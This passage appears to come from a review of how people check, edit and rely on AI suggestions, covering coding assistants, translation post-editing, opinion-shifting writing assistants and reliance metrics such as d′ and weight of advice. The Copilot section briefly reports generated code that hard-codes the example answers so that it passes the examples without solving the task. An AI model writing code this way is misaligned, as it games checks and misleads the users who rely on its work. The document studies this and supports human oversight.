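A check costs time, and it pays off only if the suggestion is wrong and the person notices. Let *c* be the cost of the check, *q* the chance that the suggestion contains an error, *d* the chance that the check finds it, and *L* the loss that finding it now would prevent. On average, the check is worth making when

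*c* < *q* × *d* × *L*.

Suppose Copilot suggests a ten-line function for converting dates, and there is a 15% chance that it contains an error. Reading the function takes 30 seconds and finds 60% of errors. If a missed error takes 20 minutes to debug later, reading saves an average of 0.15 × 0.6 × 1,200 seconds, or 108 seconds. Subtracting the 30 seconds of reading leaves a net saving of 78 seconds. The next table compares reading with a two-second glance that finds 20% of errors and two minutes of testing that finds 90%. All the figures are invented.

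| Check | Net saving if an error costs 1 minute | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glance | −0.2 s | 34 s | 214 s |
| Reading | −25 s | 78 s | 618 s |
| Testing | −112 s | 42 s | 852 s |

If an error would waste only a minute, the programmer should accept the function and deal with any problem when it appears. If it would waste 20 minutes, she should read the function first, and if it would waste two hours, she should test it. Skipping or deferring a check can therefore be sensible. A deferred check is easier and more likely to succeed because the text is coloured and the block of code is finished. But she may forget to return to it, or build more code on top of the error, which increases the time lost.

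People can only act on their own estimates of these quantities, and trust affects their estimate of *q*. Someone who believes that the tool is never wrong has no reason to make even the quickest check. A person who has approved a hundred harmless commands from an agent may stop reading them for the same reason. The person who checks may also not be the one who suffers the loss, as when a programmer on a deadline saves 30 seconds by not reading a suggestion and a colleague loses the two hours.

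### An experiment with mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits. Many psychologists and designers have instead treated over-reliance as a bias that is hard to avoid, partly because showing people the AI's explanations usually failed to reduce it. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that in those earlier experiments, using the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, a person answering a question about a passage could read either the passage or a written argument for the AI's answer. If people do weigh effort against benefits, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only when it makes checking much easier than working out the answer alone.

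They tested this with mazes, because a larger maze is harder to solve but needs no special knowledge. In the study that varied difficulty, 340 people recruited online had to choose the true exit from four. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved on their own in pilot tests. Half the participants saw only the recommended exit. The other half also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall, so these participants could check a recommendation just by following the line.

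The researchers measured the wrong-acceptance rate, the share of wrong recommendations that people accepted. Among people who saw no route, it was higher in medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than in easy ones (10 by 10), which is consistent with people checking less when checking is harder. In hard mazes (50 by 50), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who did not. In easy mazes the route made no difference, which the researchers had also predicted, since anyone can solve an easy maze quickly. They had expected an effect in medium mazes too, but found none.

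Four more studies varied other parts of the calculation. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they took less effort to use. A highlighted route, for example, reduced it more than a written list of turns. Paying participants more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance, as the inequality implies, because they then lost more money by making a mistake. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when the explanations were easier to use and when the mazes were harder.

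The results are good evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes, but it is less clear how far the results apply to explanations in real tools. The highlighted route made checking easier and very likely to succeed, because every wrong route visibly broke the rules of the maze. When a language model explains wrong code it has written, the explanation may be just as wrong and still read well. The participants also got no feedback during the main part of the study, so they could not learn from a missed error as a programmer can when her program crashes.

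### Reading code and running it

Tang and colleagues asked 28 participants, mostly students, to find and repair errors in the same three Java projects, which Copilot had partly written. Half knew where the code came from. Of the other 14, 11 never realised that an AI had written it. Participants who knew fixed 58% of the errors on average, compared with 45% for the rest. They also searched more, used Copilot more and reported a heavier mental workload.

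Knowing the source may have raised people's estimate of *q* in the inequality, so that they made more effort. It may also have raised *d* by telling them where to look. Several participants said they examined the logic of AI-written code more closely than its syntax, because they thought Copilot rarely made syntax errors. The groups were small and the result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.042). Both groups also knew their job was to find errors, unlike a programmer who wants to finish a feature.

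Eye tracking showed that participants looked back and forth repeatedly between the code and the comments above it. Those comments had served as the prompts for Copilot, so the researchers think participants were comparing the request with Copilot's code. Participants also ran the code and looked at the output about 7.5 times per task, often after adding lines to print intermediate values, and used the debugger, which steps through a program line by line, about 2.4 times.

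Reading code can reveal errors that running it misses. For a task about finding the best path through a grid, Copilot had written conditions that returned the answers to the examples in the instructions. Such a program can pass every example and be useless for any other input. Participants who read it were puzzled by the unexplained numbers and eventually worked out what Copilot had done. Other errors took only common sense to spot, such as a class for lions that gave them feathers.

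Some participants had Copilot write comments explaining the code, which made it easier to read. These comments resemble the highlighted route in the mazes, except that they aren't guaranteed to make a mistake visible. Other participants decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. One said they had spent a long time working out the details of the generated code, and next time might delete it all and start again.

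The balance between reading code and running it seems to have shifted as people have come to use chat assistants for whole tasks. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 76 developers, most of them students with several years of programming experience. Each had 25 minutes for a task involving either GitHub's programming interface or a database. Sixty-two could use any AI assistant, most often ChatGPT, and 14 worked without one. The developers then divided their own recordings into intervals and described each interval by its intention, the actions and tools involved, and their emotion on a seven-point scale. The researchers call this model S-IASE (state, intention, action, supporting tool and emotion). It separates a person's goal, such as resolving an error, from what they do about it, such as asking ChatGPT or reading the code.

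Developers who used AI labelled running code in a larger share of their intervals than those who worked without it (by 9.6 percentage points), and reading in a smaller share (by 14.6 points). For someone with 20 intervals, that means about two more that involved running code and three fewer that involved reading. AI users also used search engines much less. Wu and colleagues call the resulting habit "prompt-run-check". A developer pastes in the AI's code, runs it and, if it seems to work, moves on without trying to understand it. AI users also evaluated suggestions more often, as expected, because people without an assistant had few to evaluate.

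Quick checks of this kind did not catch every mistake. Of the 62 developers with AI, 32 finished their whole task, but only 10 of those got every part right. The time limit may have prevented some of them from testing properly. None of the 14 developers without AI finished, so using AI and checking quickly may still have been the better strategy. But the comparison is not fair, because the researchers put people who rarely or never used AI for programming in the group without it.

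In interviews, some participants explained why they had or hadn't checked AI output. One searched Google for a link from ChatGPT before using it, and the link turned out to be correct. Another assumed that ChatGPT was always right and that any wrong output must come from a bad prompt. A third spent three minutes checking their laptop when AI-written code failed. People who blame the prompt or the computer will look for the error in the wrong place, so even a long check may be unlikely to find it.

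### Typing rhythm and gaze as signs of effort

Labeling recordings takes people a lot of time, so researchers have looked for signs of mental effort that a computer can record automatically. In *Typing Behavior in Human-LLM Interaction*, Schütz, Cherif and colleagues (2026) measured how 36 people typed prompts for easy and hard tasks. On hard tasks, people pressed more keys, typed more slowly, paused more and reported a higher workload. Using a phone or a desktop computer made less difference than task difficulty did. People's typing did not predict how useful they would find the answer.

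Typing rhythm might therefore help an assistant recognise a hard task, where checking the answer is also likely to take more effort. But it only measures the effort of writing the request. Once the answer arrives, a pause in typing could mean that the person is reading it carefully or has left the desk.

*GazeCopilot* (2025) describes a system that adjusts the prompts it sends to an AI assistant based on how long people's eyes fixate and how large their pupils are. These prompts helped people understand code faster and more accurately than ordinary text prompts did. If that holds up in everyday work, it would make it easier to check suggestions by reading them. People would not necessarily check more often, though, and someone can understand what a piece of code does without noticing that it does the wrong thing.

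### Set tasks and self-made labels

Nearly all this evidence comes from short tasks that the researchers chose. Participants would not have to deal with any bugs later, so they lost almost nothing by missing an error, and the inequality predicts that they would check less than they do at work. But they also knew that researchers were recording them, which may have made them more careful. Screen recordings of developers working on their own projects, such as those made by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoid the problem of assigned tasks.

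Labels also have weaknesses. In the Copilot study, participants chose "I don't know" 353 times, mostly because the video was unclear, and the researchers left those stretches out. When Wu and colleagues later showed 20 of their participants the final list of categories, 15 strongly agreed with it and five were unsure because they could not always tell what their intentions had been. Long intervals can also hide brief checks. Twenty intervals in 25 minutes average more than a minute each, so a two-second glance at a suggestion would be labeled as part of another activity, while the stretches in the Copilot study were short enough to capture it.

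Ordinary logs can't yet replace the labels. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model on data from 20 of their 21 programmers to identify what the remaining one was doing just before each suggestion appeared, and repeated this with each programmer left out in turn. The model was right 30.8% of the time, compared with 24.9% for always guessing the most common activity. It was somewhat better at telling checking apart from all other activities, with an AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. More labelled sessions might improve the model, but each 12-minute session took about an hour of a programmer's time to record and label.

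## What people edit and what they leave in place

People often edit a suggestion after accepting it. In the Copilot labelling study, for example, programmers later edited more than half of the suggestions they had accepted without checking. To find out how much people edit, researchers compare the suggestion with the final text and record the typing and pauses in between.

### Edit distance, keystrokes and pauses

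The usual way to compare a suggestion with the final version is the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which counts the single-character changes between them. Suppose an email program suggests "The meeting is on Monday", which is 24 characters long. The table shows four ways a writer might respond.

| What the writer does | Edit distance | Keys pressed | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes "Monday" and types "Sunday" | 2 | 12 | 92% |
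| Deletes "The meeting is" and types "We meet" | 8 | 21 | 67% |
| Changes "Monday" to "Friday", then back again | 0 | 24 | 100% |
| Checks her calendar for a minute and changes nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The change to Sunday has a much smaller edit distance than the rewording, although it is the only response that leaves the sentence with a different meaning. Edit distance also compares only the first and last versions, so it is zero for the writer who tried Friday and went back, even though she pressed the most keys. Counting keystrokes captures her work but also depends on typing habits. A writer who replaced only the first two letters of "Monday" would need 4 keys for the edit that took 12 in the table.

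Neither measure captures the minute spent with the calendar, which may have been the most careful of the four checks. A timestamped log records that minute as a pause, and translation researchers use pauses as a sign of mental effort. Because people also pause to take breaks, researchers often discard very long pauses, which may also remove some long checks. The retained share is no better at distinguishing examined text from unread text.

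### Edits to suggested code

Javahar, Budhrani and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking CodeWhisperer*, studied edits to suggestions from CodeWhisperer, Amazon's code completion tool. They first watched screen recordings of ten computer science students to decide which events to log. Ten other students, nine of them postgraduates, then did the same six Python tasks with a logging plugin in the editor. The tasks progressed from simple ones, such as printing the date a week from now, to renaming and merging files across folders.

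The plugin recorded insertions, deletions, copying, pasting and moves in and out of the editor, but not which text came from CodeWhisperer. The researchers inferred that from insertions of more than three characters at once, so the editor's own completion of a long variable name could look like an AI suggestion.

Javahar and colleagues distinguished two kinds of insertion and four kinds of deletion. An insertion either filled an empty line or completed a line the student had begun, and about four in five completed a started line. Students deleted text by removing a single letter, backspacing through a word letter by letter, selecting part of a line or clearing the whole line. Completing a started line and backspacing through a word were the two most common events at every level of difficulty, each making up 20–29% of the total. The researchers describe this as incremental refinement, in which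 people accept the end of a line and then adjust it. However, the deletion counts include students correcting their own typing, so they don't measure edits to AI text alone.

Some students accepted suggestions they had no intention of keeping. One accepted the comment "Write a program that prints your favorite color", deleted everything after "Write a program tha" and typed a different instruction. The student kept about 40% of the characters but none of the suggestion's specific content. Students also wrote or accepted comments such as "get the date from the file name", waited for CodeWhisperer to supply the code and then deleted the comment. A low retained share for comments may therefore mean that the comments had already produced the code students wanted.

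The submitted programs contained 39% of the code lines that the researchers attributed to CodeWhisperer for the easiest tasks, 58% for the middle ones and 65% for the hardest. For comments, the figures were 38%, 58% and 88%. Javahar and colleagues suggest that students either grew more familiar with the tool or accepted more help when the work got harder. The tasks came in order of difficulty, so either explanation could account for the increase. Several students have no recorded activity in some tasks, possibly because logging failed, and one student has identical counts in all 11 categories for the middle and hardest tasks, which looks like a copying error.

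### What translators change

Many professional translators now routinely correct machine-translated drafts, a task known as post-editing. Researchers have measured it by editing time, keystrokes and pauses since at least 2001. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) used editing logs to test whether highlighting likely errors in a draft changes what translators edit.

Of the 42 professionals who took part, 24 did the main task, 12 working from English into Italian and 12 from English into Dutch. They corrected drafts of biomedical abstracts and social media posts by NLLB, an openly available translation model. In each language, three translators saw plain drafts and nine saw drafts with highlights. For three of the nine, the highlights came from a model trained on errors that humans had marked. For another three, they showed where NLLB had been uncertain, and for the last three, they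 showed words that at least two of three other professionals had changed in the same draft. The researchers had timed everyone beforehand so that each group would include fast, average and slow translators.

In Italian, translators who saw highlights edited 12–16% of the characters, compared with 5% for those who saw plain drafts. In Dutch the highlights had the opposite effect, with translators editing 9–11% instead of 14%.

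An edit to highlighted text could mean that the highlight marked a real problem or that it prompted a change nobody would otherwise have made. To estimate how much each contributed, Sarti and colleagues counted how many of the edits by translators who saw plain drafts fell on text that was highlighted for other translators. The table shows the results for highlights based on other professionals' changes. The last column is calculated from the ratios that Sarti and colleagues report.

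| Group | Highlighted text edited | Other text edited |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, highlights hidden | 18% | 3% |
| Italian, highlights shown | 37% | 8% |
| Dutch, highlights hidden | 28% | 11% |
| Dutch, highlights shown | 26% | 6% |

Even translators who couldn't see the highlights edited the highlighted text much more than the rest, so the highlights marked likely problems. Showing the highlights to the Italian translators doubled their editing of highlighted text and more than doubled their editing of the rest. Showing them to the Dutch translators barely changed their editing of highlighted text but halved their editing of the rest, perhaps because they assumed that unmarked text was correct.

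Sarti and colleagues think cultural differences may help explain the contrast between the languages. The increase in Italian was statistically significant in a model that allowed for differences between individuals. But each group had only three people, and translators differed greatly in how often they left a passage untouched. One or two people who rarely change a draft could account for much of the low Italian baseline.

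The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors in the drafts, such as swapped numbers and statements with "not" added. Translators who saw highlights edited 16–20% more of these errors than those who did not. Yet most translators said afterwards that the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would have missed, and several called them distracting. People can evidently be wrong about whether a machine has affected their edits.

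None of the highlights made translators consistently faster. Sarti and colleagues compared how fast people worked with highlights and on a later set of drafts without them. With highlights, two-thirds of the translators were slower on biomedical texts, some taking twice as long, but two-thirds were faster on social media posts, by up to three times. The researchers suspect that translators stop to check terminology when a term in a medical abstract is highlighted, but can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a post. Checking a medical term may take several minutes and lead to no edit.

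### Editing by asking again

People who write with a chatbot can ask it for another draft instead of editing the first one themselves. In *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025) analysed such requests in 250,000 writing sessions from Bing Copilot, recorded between April and October 2024, and 68,000 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to label each message as an original request or one of 11 kinds of follow-up.

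Users most often followed up by restating the request, adding detail, asking a question about the answer, asking for more versions, or asking for changes to the style or content. These follow-ups were found in 18–30% of sessions, while explicit praise, complaints and thanks each appeared in only 1–5%. A company that looked only for complaints would miss most users who wanted something different. Restating a request probably means the first answer missed the point, but people also do it because seeing a draft has changed their minds.

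Mysore and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which summarises many features as a few combinations, to find follow-ups that tend to occur together. Seven patterns accounted for 80–85% of the variation between sessions. This does not simplify the data much, because there were only 11 kinds of follow-up and most of the seven patterns consisted largely of a single kind. The order of the patterns is more interesting, because restating the request and asking for more output came first in both collections, although the two services had different interfaces and users.

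People asked for different things depending on what they were writing. Those who wanted a product name or an email subject line often asked for more options. Those writing scripts or inventing fictional characters also asked for more, but usually to build up a long text in stages. People working on professional or technical documents were more likely to ask questions, for example about what such a document should contain.

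The researchers kept only sessions with at least two user messages, so their figures can't be used to count the people who took the first draft as it was. The logs also don't cover what happened after someone copied a draft into a document. Measuring the edit distance between drafts wouldn't help much in finding how much users edited. If a user types "make it shorter" and the chatbot rewrites every sentence, the distance is large, but the user has written only three words and the chatbot wrote both drafts.

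### How suggested ideas get into a text

The amount of AI text a writer kept doesn't show when the suggestions arrived or what the writer was about to say. *Ink and Algorithm* (2024), a study of timing in AI-assisted writing, makes a similar criticism of earlier work that sorted writers only by how much they used AI. Timing is central to Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues' account of writing in *Reactive Writers* (2026).

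In one study, researchers asked 19 people in the US and UK to write a post about whether social media is good for society. An assistant built on the language model GPT-3 offered text at the cursor whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. The researchers had instructed it to argue for one side. Right afterwards, each participant watched a replay of the session and explained what they had been thinking.

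Writers often pause to work out the next sentence, so the suggestions arrived while they were thinking. One participant said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." Judging a finished sentence also took less effort than composing one. Participants asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought, and several accepted text only because it didn't contradict what they planned to say.

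After accepting a suggestion, participants usually kept its main idea but replaced words, shortened sentences and added examples from their lives. One participant accepted two general sentences in favour of social media, then explained from personal experience why they were true. The same participant deleted "overall" from a suggested statement that social media is good for society, because they weren't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms, but kept the rest of the statement. Some participants who disliked a suggestion wrote a paragraph arguing against it, so even a rejected suggestion could set the topic. Bhat and colleagues call this way of working reactive writing.

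Most participants still felt in control. One noticed that the post had moved away from their original neutral position but was comfortable with that because "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back." Another said that turning down some suggestions showed they had not been influenced. Three found the assistant a constant nuisance, and one of them tried to type fast enough to stop it from interrupting.

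Bhat and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a larger group, using public logs from an earlier experiment on the same question, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). After removing incomplete and unusual records, they had 1,291 sessions. People wrote without AI in 462 of these, with suggestions from a favourable assistant in 423, and with suggestions from a critical one in 406.

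To trace ideas, the researchers treated each one as a topic. A language model proposed topics for a sample of sentences, software grouped several thousand proposals into 40 clusters, and two researchers merged and split these by hand into a final list of 20, such as "mental health" and "addiction and distraction". GPT-4o then divided each stretch of writing between pauses into segments and assigned topics to them. Because the logs distinguish accepted text from typed text, the researchers could check whether a suggested topic also appeared in what people had typed themselves.

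On average, people with an assistant took 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner (in around 249 seconds, compared with 269). Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. Bhat and colleagues estimate from the pauses of people without AI that suggestions would have been on their screens for 72 seconds. The assistant therefore seems to have added around 40 seconds of reading and judging, which would explain why it saved so little time.

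When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were 3.97 times as high as when they saw none. The odds that it appeared in text they had typed themselves were 1.65 times as high. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. If a topic would otherwise have a 20% chance of appearing, multiplying the odds by 3.97 raises that chance to about 50%, and multiplying by 1.65 raises it to about 29%.

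These ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence. It based its suggestions on the text so far, so someone already writing about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness and might have continued on that topic anyway. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal". Comparing the groups avoids this problem because the researchers decided which side each assistant would argue. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than those without AI, and people with the favourable one wrote more about staying in touch with friends and the wider world. The assistants therefore changed what people wrote about, though it is unclear how much any single suggestion contributed.

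Topic is also a crude measure of ideas, because an essay that calls the fear of addiction exaggerated has the same topic as one that shares the fear. Slow accepts, in which a writer types out a suggestion by hand, would count as the writer's own text.

### Whether the freedom to edit preserves authorship

An assistant can change what people write without suggesting anything they disagree with, because people agree with far more statements than they can fit into a post. Someone may believe both that social media spreads false news and that it keeps distant relatives in touch. With a critical assistant she writes mostly about false news, and with a favourable one mostly about relatives. She has no reason to edit either post, because she agrees with every sentence in it. The participants who felt in control did not account for this. They reasoned that whatever remained was their own view, because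 they could change or delete any sentence and would have changed the ones they disagreed with.

One interviewee had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but ended up accepting criticisms because "they weren't wrong." Another agreed with the critical assistant that social media is harmful, but would probably have given a different reason without its suggestions. Being able to edit kept these writers from endorsing claims they rejected, but they still left out points they would otherwise have made. Editing protects people even less if they stop reading the suggestions. Two participants said that after a few sentences they had begun pressing Tab before reaching the end of a suggestion.

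The effect may be easier to see across many writers than in any one text. In the logs, people with an assistant covered a narrower range of topics than people without one, as expected when the assistant argues for one side. *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) cites evidence that assistants without an assigned opinion also reduce variety, because many users incorporate similar suggestions. This could happen even if each user approved every sentence in their own text.

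Writers can reasonably be considered authors even when an assistant suggests ideas to them. People also get ideas from books, friends and essay questions, and they can hold an idea without having invented it. One participant said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own and welcomed the help. Writers with an assistant also typed more than two-thirds of their text themselves, and some used that text to argue against the suggestions. On this view, the assistant reminded people of things they already believed, and they kept the ones that suited them.

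An assistant that only reminds people of certain points can change what they write without changing what they think, so a one-sided post is weak evidence of persuasion. The better test is whether people's opinions change. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote about social media with a favourable assistant, a critical one or none, and then answered a survey about their own views. Another 500 people judged the opinions expressed in the posts. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with an assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people without one, and significantly more likely to say that they held the same opinion.

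The groups should have started with similar views, so prior agreement is unlikely to explain the difference in the survey. But the researchers had no earlier answers to compare with, and they gave the survey right after the writing. People who have just listed the harms of social media may give those harms more weight for a few minutes, or may want their answers to match their post.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, reports two later experiments with 2,582 people that found the same kind of shift on several political questions. In the second, researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The views of people who wrote without suggestions did not change. The second experiment is stronger evidence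 against the idea that writers merely kept what they already agreed with, because it compares their views with their own earlier opinions as well as with a control group.

*Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that biased suggestions shifted opinions by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. A group that was neutral on the death penalty, for instance, would move from 3 to 3.5. The shift reportedly occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text. If so, the text they kept can't easily explain it, although people chose whether to accept, so those who refused may have differed from the rest in other ways. Most participants considered the suggestions reasonable and didn't notice the bias or the change in their own views, and warnings about possible bias made little difference.

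Together, the experiments suggest that AI suggestions influence people rather than merely match what they already think, at least when an assistant consistently argues for one side. The effect of an everyday writing tool could be much smaller. The length of the suggestions may also matter. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of single-word suggestions, cites earlier work in which longer suggestions had more effect on the opinions people expressed. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word has less room to introduce an argument than an assistant that suggests a whole sentence.

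The experiments show less about where particular ideas came from. To find out, researchers could ask people to list the points they intend to make before they see any suggestions, then compare the list with the finished text. Making a list might itself keep writers to their plan, so half of them should write without one. Researchers could also choose the topic of each suggestion at random, regardless of what the person had typed. If people then wrote more about the topics suggested to them, the suggestions must have been the cause.

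To test whether adopted ideas persist without people noticing, researchers would have to follow up with the same people about a month later. They could repeat the opinion survey and ask the writers to mark which ideas in their old posts came from the assistant. They could then check the answers against the log and count the mistakes.

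## Whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice

To find out how well people judge an AI's advice, researchers use tasks with known answers, such as logic puzzles or scans with an established diagnosis. They then compare what people do when the advice is right with what they do when it is wrong. Nobody can say which suggestions the essay writers should have rejected, because there is no agreed answer to whether social media is good for society.

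### Two rates instead of one

Suppose an AI system advises a doctor on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. The table gives invented figures for her responses.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor accepts | 72 | 12 |
| Doctor rejects | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 80 | 20 |

Her correct-acceptance rate, *a1*, is 72/80, or 0.90. Her wrong-acceptance rate, *a0*, is 12/20, or 0.60. For someone supervising an agent, *a0* could be the share of dangerous commands she approves.

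The ordinary acceptance rate combines *a1* and *a0*. If *r* is the share of advice that is right, the acceptance rate is *r* × *a1* + (1 − *r*) × *a0*, which is 84% for this doctor. A colleague who accepted a random 84 of the 100 suggestions without reading them would have the same acceptance rate, but her *a1* and *a0* would both be about 0.84. The acceptance rate also depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right in only half the cases and the doctor's *a1* and *a0* stayed the same, the doctor's acceptance rate would fall to 75%.

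Even when the correct answer is known, researchers have to decide which answers count as right. Radiologists rate mammograms (breast X-rays) on the BI-RADS scale, from 1 (nothing suspicious) to 5 (very likely cancer). *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee radiologists, treated categories 4 and 5 as the same answer because both mean that the finding is probably malignant. A stricter rule would have counted more of the trainees' answers as wrong.

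That study recorded automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence, whenever a trainee gave the same wrong answer as the AI. But the trainee might have made that mistake without the AI, which is why the standard design has people answer both before and after they see the advice. If the doctor in the table had already reached the AI's wrong answer in 7 of the 12 cases where she accepted it, the advice misled her in at most 5.

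Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance only for cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's. Their reliance level is the probability that she then switches to the AI's answer.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can accept part of the advice. Researchers measure how far they move towards it:

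weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a doctor estimates a 20% risk that a lump is cancer, sees an AI estimate of 60%, and revises hers to 30%. Her weight of advice is (30 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The weight is negative when someone moves away from the advice, above 1 when they move past it, and undefined when their first estimate equals the advice.

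The best weight depends on who is more accurate. If neither the doctor nor the AI tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the weight that gives the smallest average squared error is

*s*² / (*s*² + *t*²),

where *s* is the typical size of the doctor's errors and *t* of the AI's. If they are equally accurate, she should meet the AI halfway. If her errors are typically 20 points and the AI's 10, her weight should be 400/500, or 0.8.

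Like an acceptance rate, an average weight of advice doesn't show whether people can tell good advice from bad. A doctor who gives every piece of advice a weight of 0.8 relies on bad advice as much as good advice. To detect this, researchers have to compare the weights she gives to each.

### Discrimination and willingness to accept

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell right advice from wrong from how willing they are to accept advice in general. It assumes that every suggestion strikes a person as more or less plausible, and that she accepts those above some threshold. Right suggestions look more plausible on average, but the two kinds overlap. If plausibility follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds, then

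*d′* = *z*(*a1*) − *z*(*a0*)

*c* = −[*z*(*a1*) + *z*(*a0*)] / 2

Here *z* turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. *d′* ("d-prime") measures discrimination, and the criterion, *c*, measures where the threshold lies.

For the doctor with an *a1* of 0.90 and an *a0* of 0.60, the *z* values are 1.28 and 0.25, which give a *d′* of about 1.03 and a criterion of about −0.77. The *d′* means that right suggestions look about one standard deviation more plausible to her than wrong ones. If she saw one of each side by side, she would pick the right one about 77% of the time. A criterion of 0 would mean she was as likely to reject a right suggestion as to accept a wrong one. Her criterion is well below 0, so she accepts many suggestions that look doubtful to her.

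Suppose someone warns her about over-reliance and she raises her threshold to the neutral point, without getting better at judging suggestions. She would then accept 70% of right suggestions and 30% of wrong ones. In the table's 100 cases, she would accept 6 wrong suggestions instead of 12, but she would reject 24 right ones instead of 8. She would judge 70 suggestions correctly, compared with 80 before the warning.

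The doctor would also judge 80 suggestions out of 100 correctly if she accepted everything, so her judgement adds nothing to this count when the AI is right 80% of the time. If the AI were right half the time, she would judge 65 correctly, compared with 50 if she accepted everything. The count gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, though they are seldom equally bad in medicine. The combined accuracy of the doctor and AI also depends on what she does after rejecting a suggestion.

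### Accepting at the wrong rate or in the wrong cases

People can judge advice sensibly and still have a high *a0*. If a wrong suggestion looks exactly like the 80% that are right, it makes sense to accept it. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, leads to contradictions. In several experiments, people with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet they lost most of their points by accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they relied on it too much.

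Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how likely the AI and the person are to be right in each kind of case. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question about each of 100 scans, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 80% of the 60 clear scans and 30% of the 40 blurred ones. The doctor follows it on 50 of the clear scans and 30 of the blurred ones.

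| Strategy | Expected right answers |
|---|---|
| Always keep the doctor's first answer | 40 |
| Always follow the AI | 60 |
| Follow the AI on clear scans only | 76 |
| Follow the AI 80 times, in the best 80 cases | 68 |
| What the doctor did | 58 |

The better of the two fixed strategies gets 60 answers right and the ideal decision-maker gets 76, so choosing case by case can add at most 16 right answers. Guo and colleagues express losses as shares of that gain. The doctor followed the AI 80 times instead of 60, which lost her at least 8 right answers, a reliance loss of 8/16, or 0.50. Because she didn't choose the best 80 cases in which to follow it, she lost another 10, a discrimination loss of 10/16, or about 0.63. The two losses add up to more than 1 because she did worse than if she had always followed the AI.

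Separating the two losses is useful because they need different remedies. Telling the doctor to follow the AI less often would reduce only the reliance loss. To reduce the discrimination loss, she would have to learn that the AI is bad at blurred scans.

It is hard to estimate how well an ideal decision-maker could do on real cases, because they don't fall into two neat kinds. For their main results, Guo and colleagues used a generous estimate, in effect assuming that the ideal decision-maker knows the outcome of each recorded case. This makes people's losses look larger than they are. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower estimate, and reached the same conclusions.

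### Radiologists with deliberately wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a BI-RADS category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the categories. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

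| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion is right, choosing the correct category is the same as accepting it, so the middle column gives *a1*. The last column gives only an upper limit on *a0*, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category. For inexperienced radiologists, *a0* was at most 80.2%, almost the same as their *a1*, so they may not have been able to tell right suggestions from wrong ones at all. For very experienced radiologists, *a0* was at most 54.5%, so their *d′* was at least about 0.8.

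Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to affect radiologists, especially those with less experience. He told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that he was surprised they also affected very experienced ones. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% includes both the harm from wrong advice and the help from right advice. According to the review, people were also responding to a simulated product, and may respond differently to a tool they use every day.

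A later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, comes closer to measuring the harm because its nine readers examined all 20 brain scans both with and without AI. They were looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms, such as a harmless widening where one vessel branches from another.

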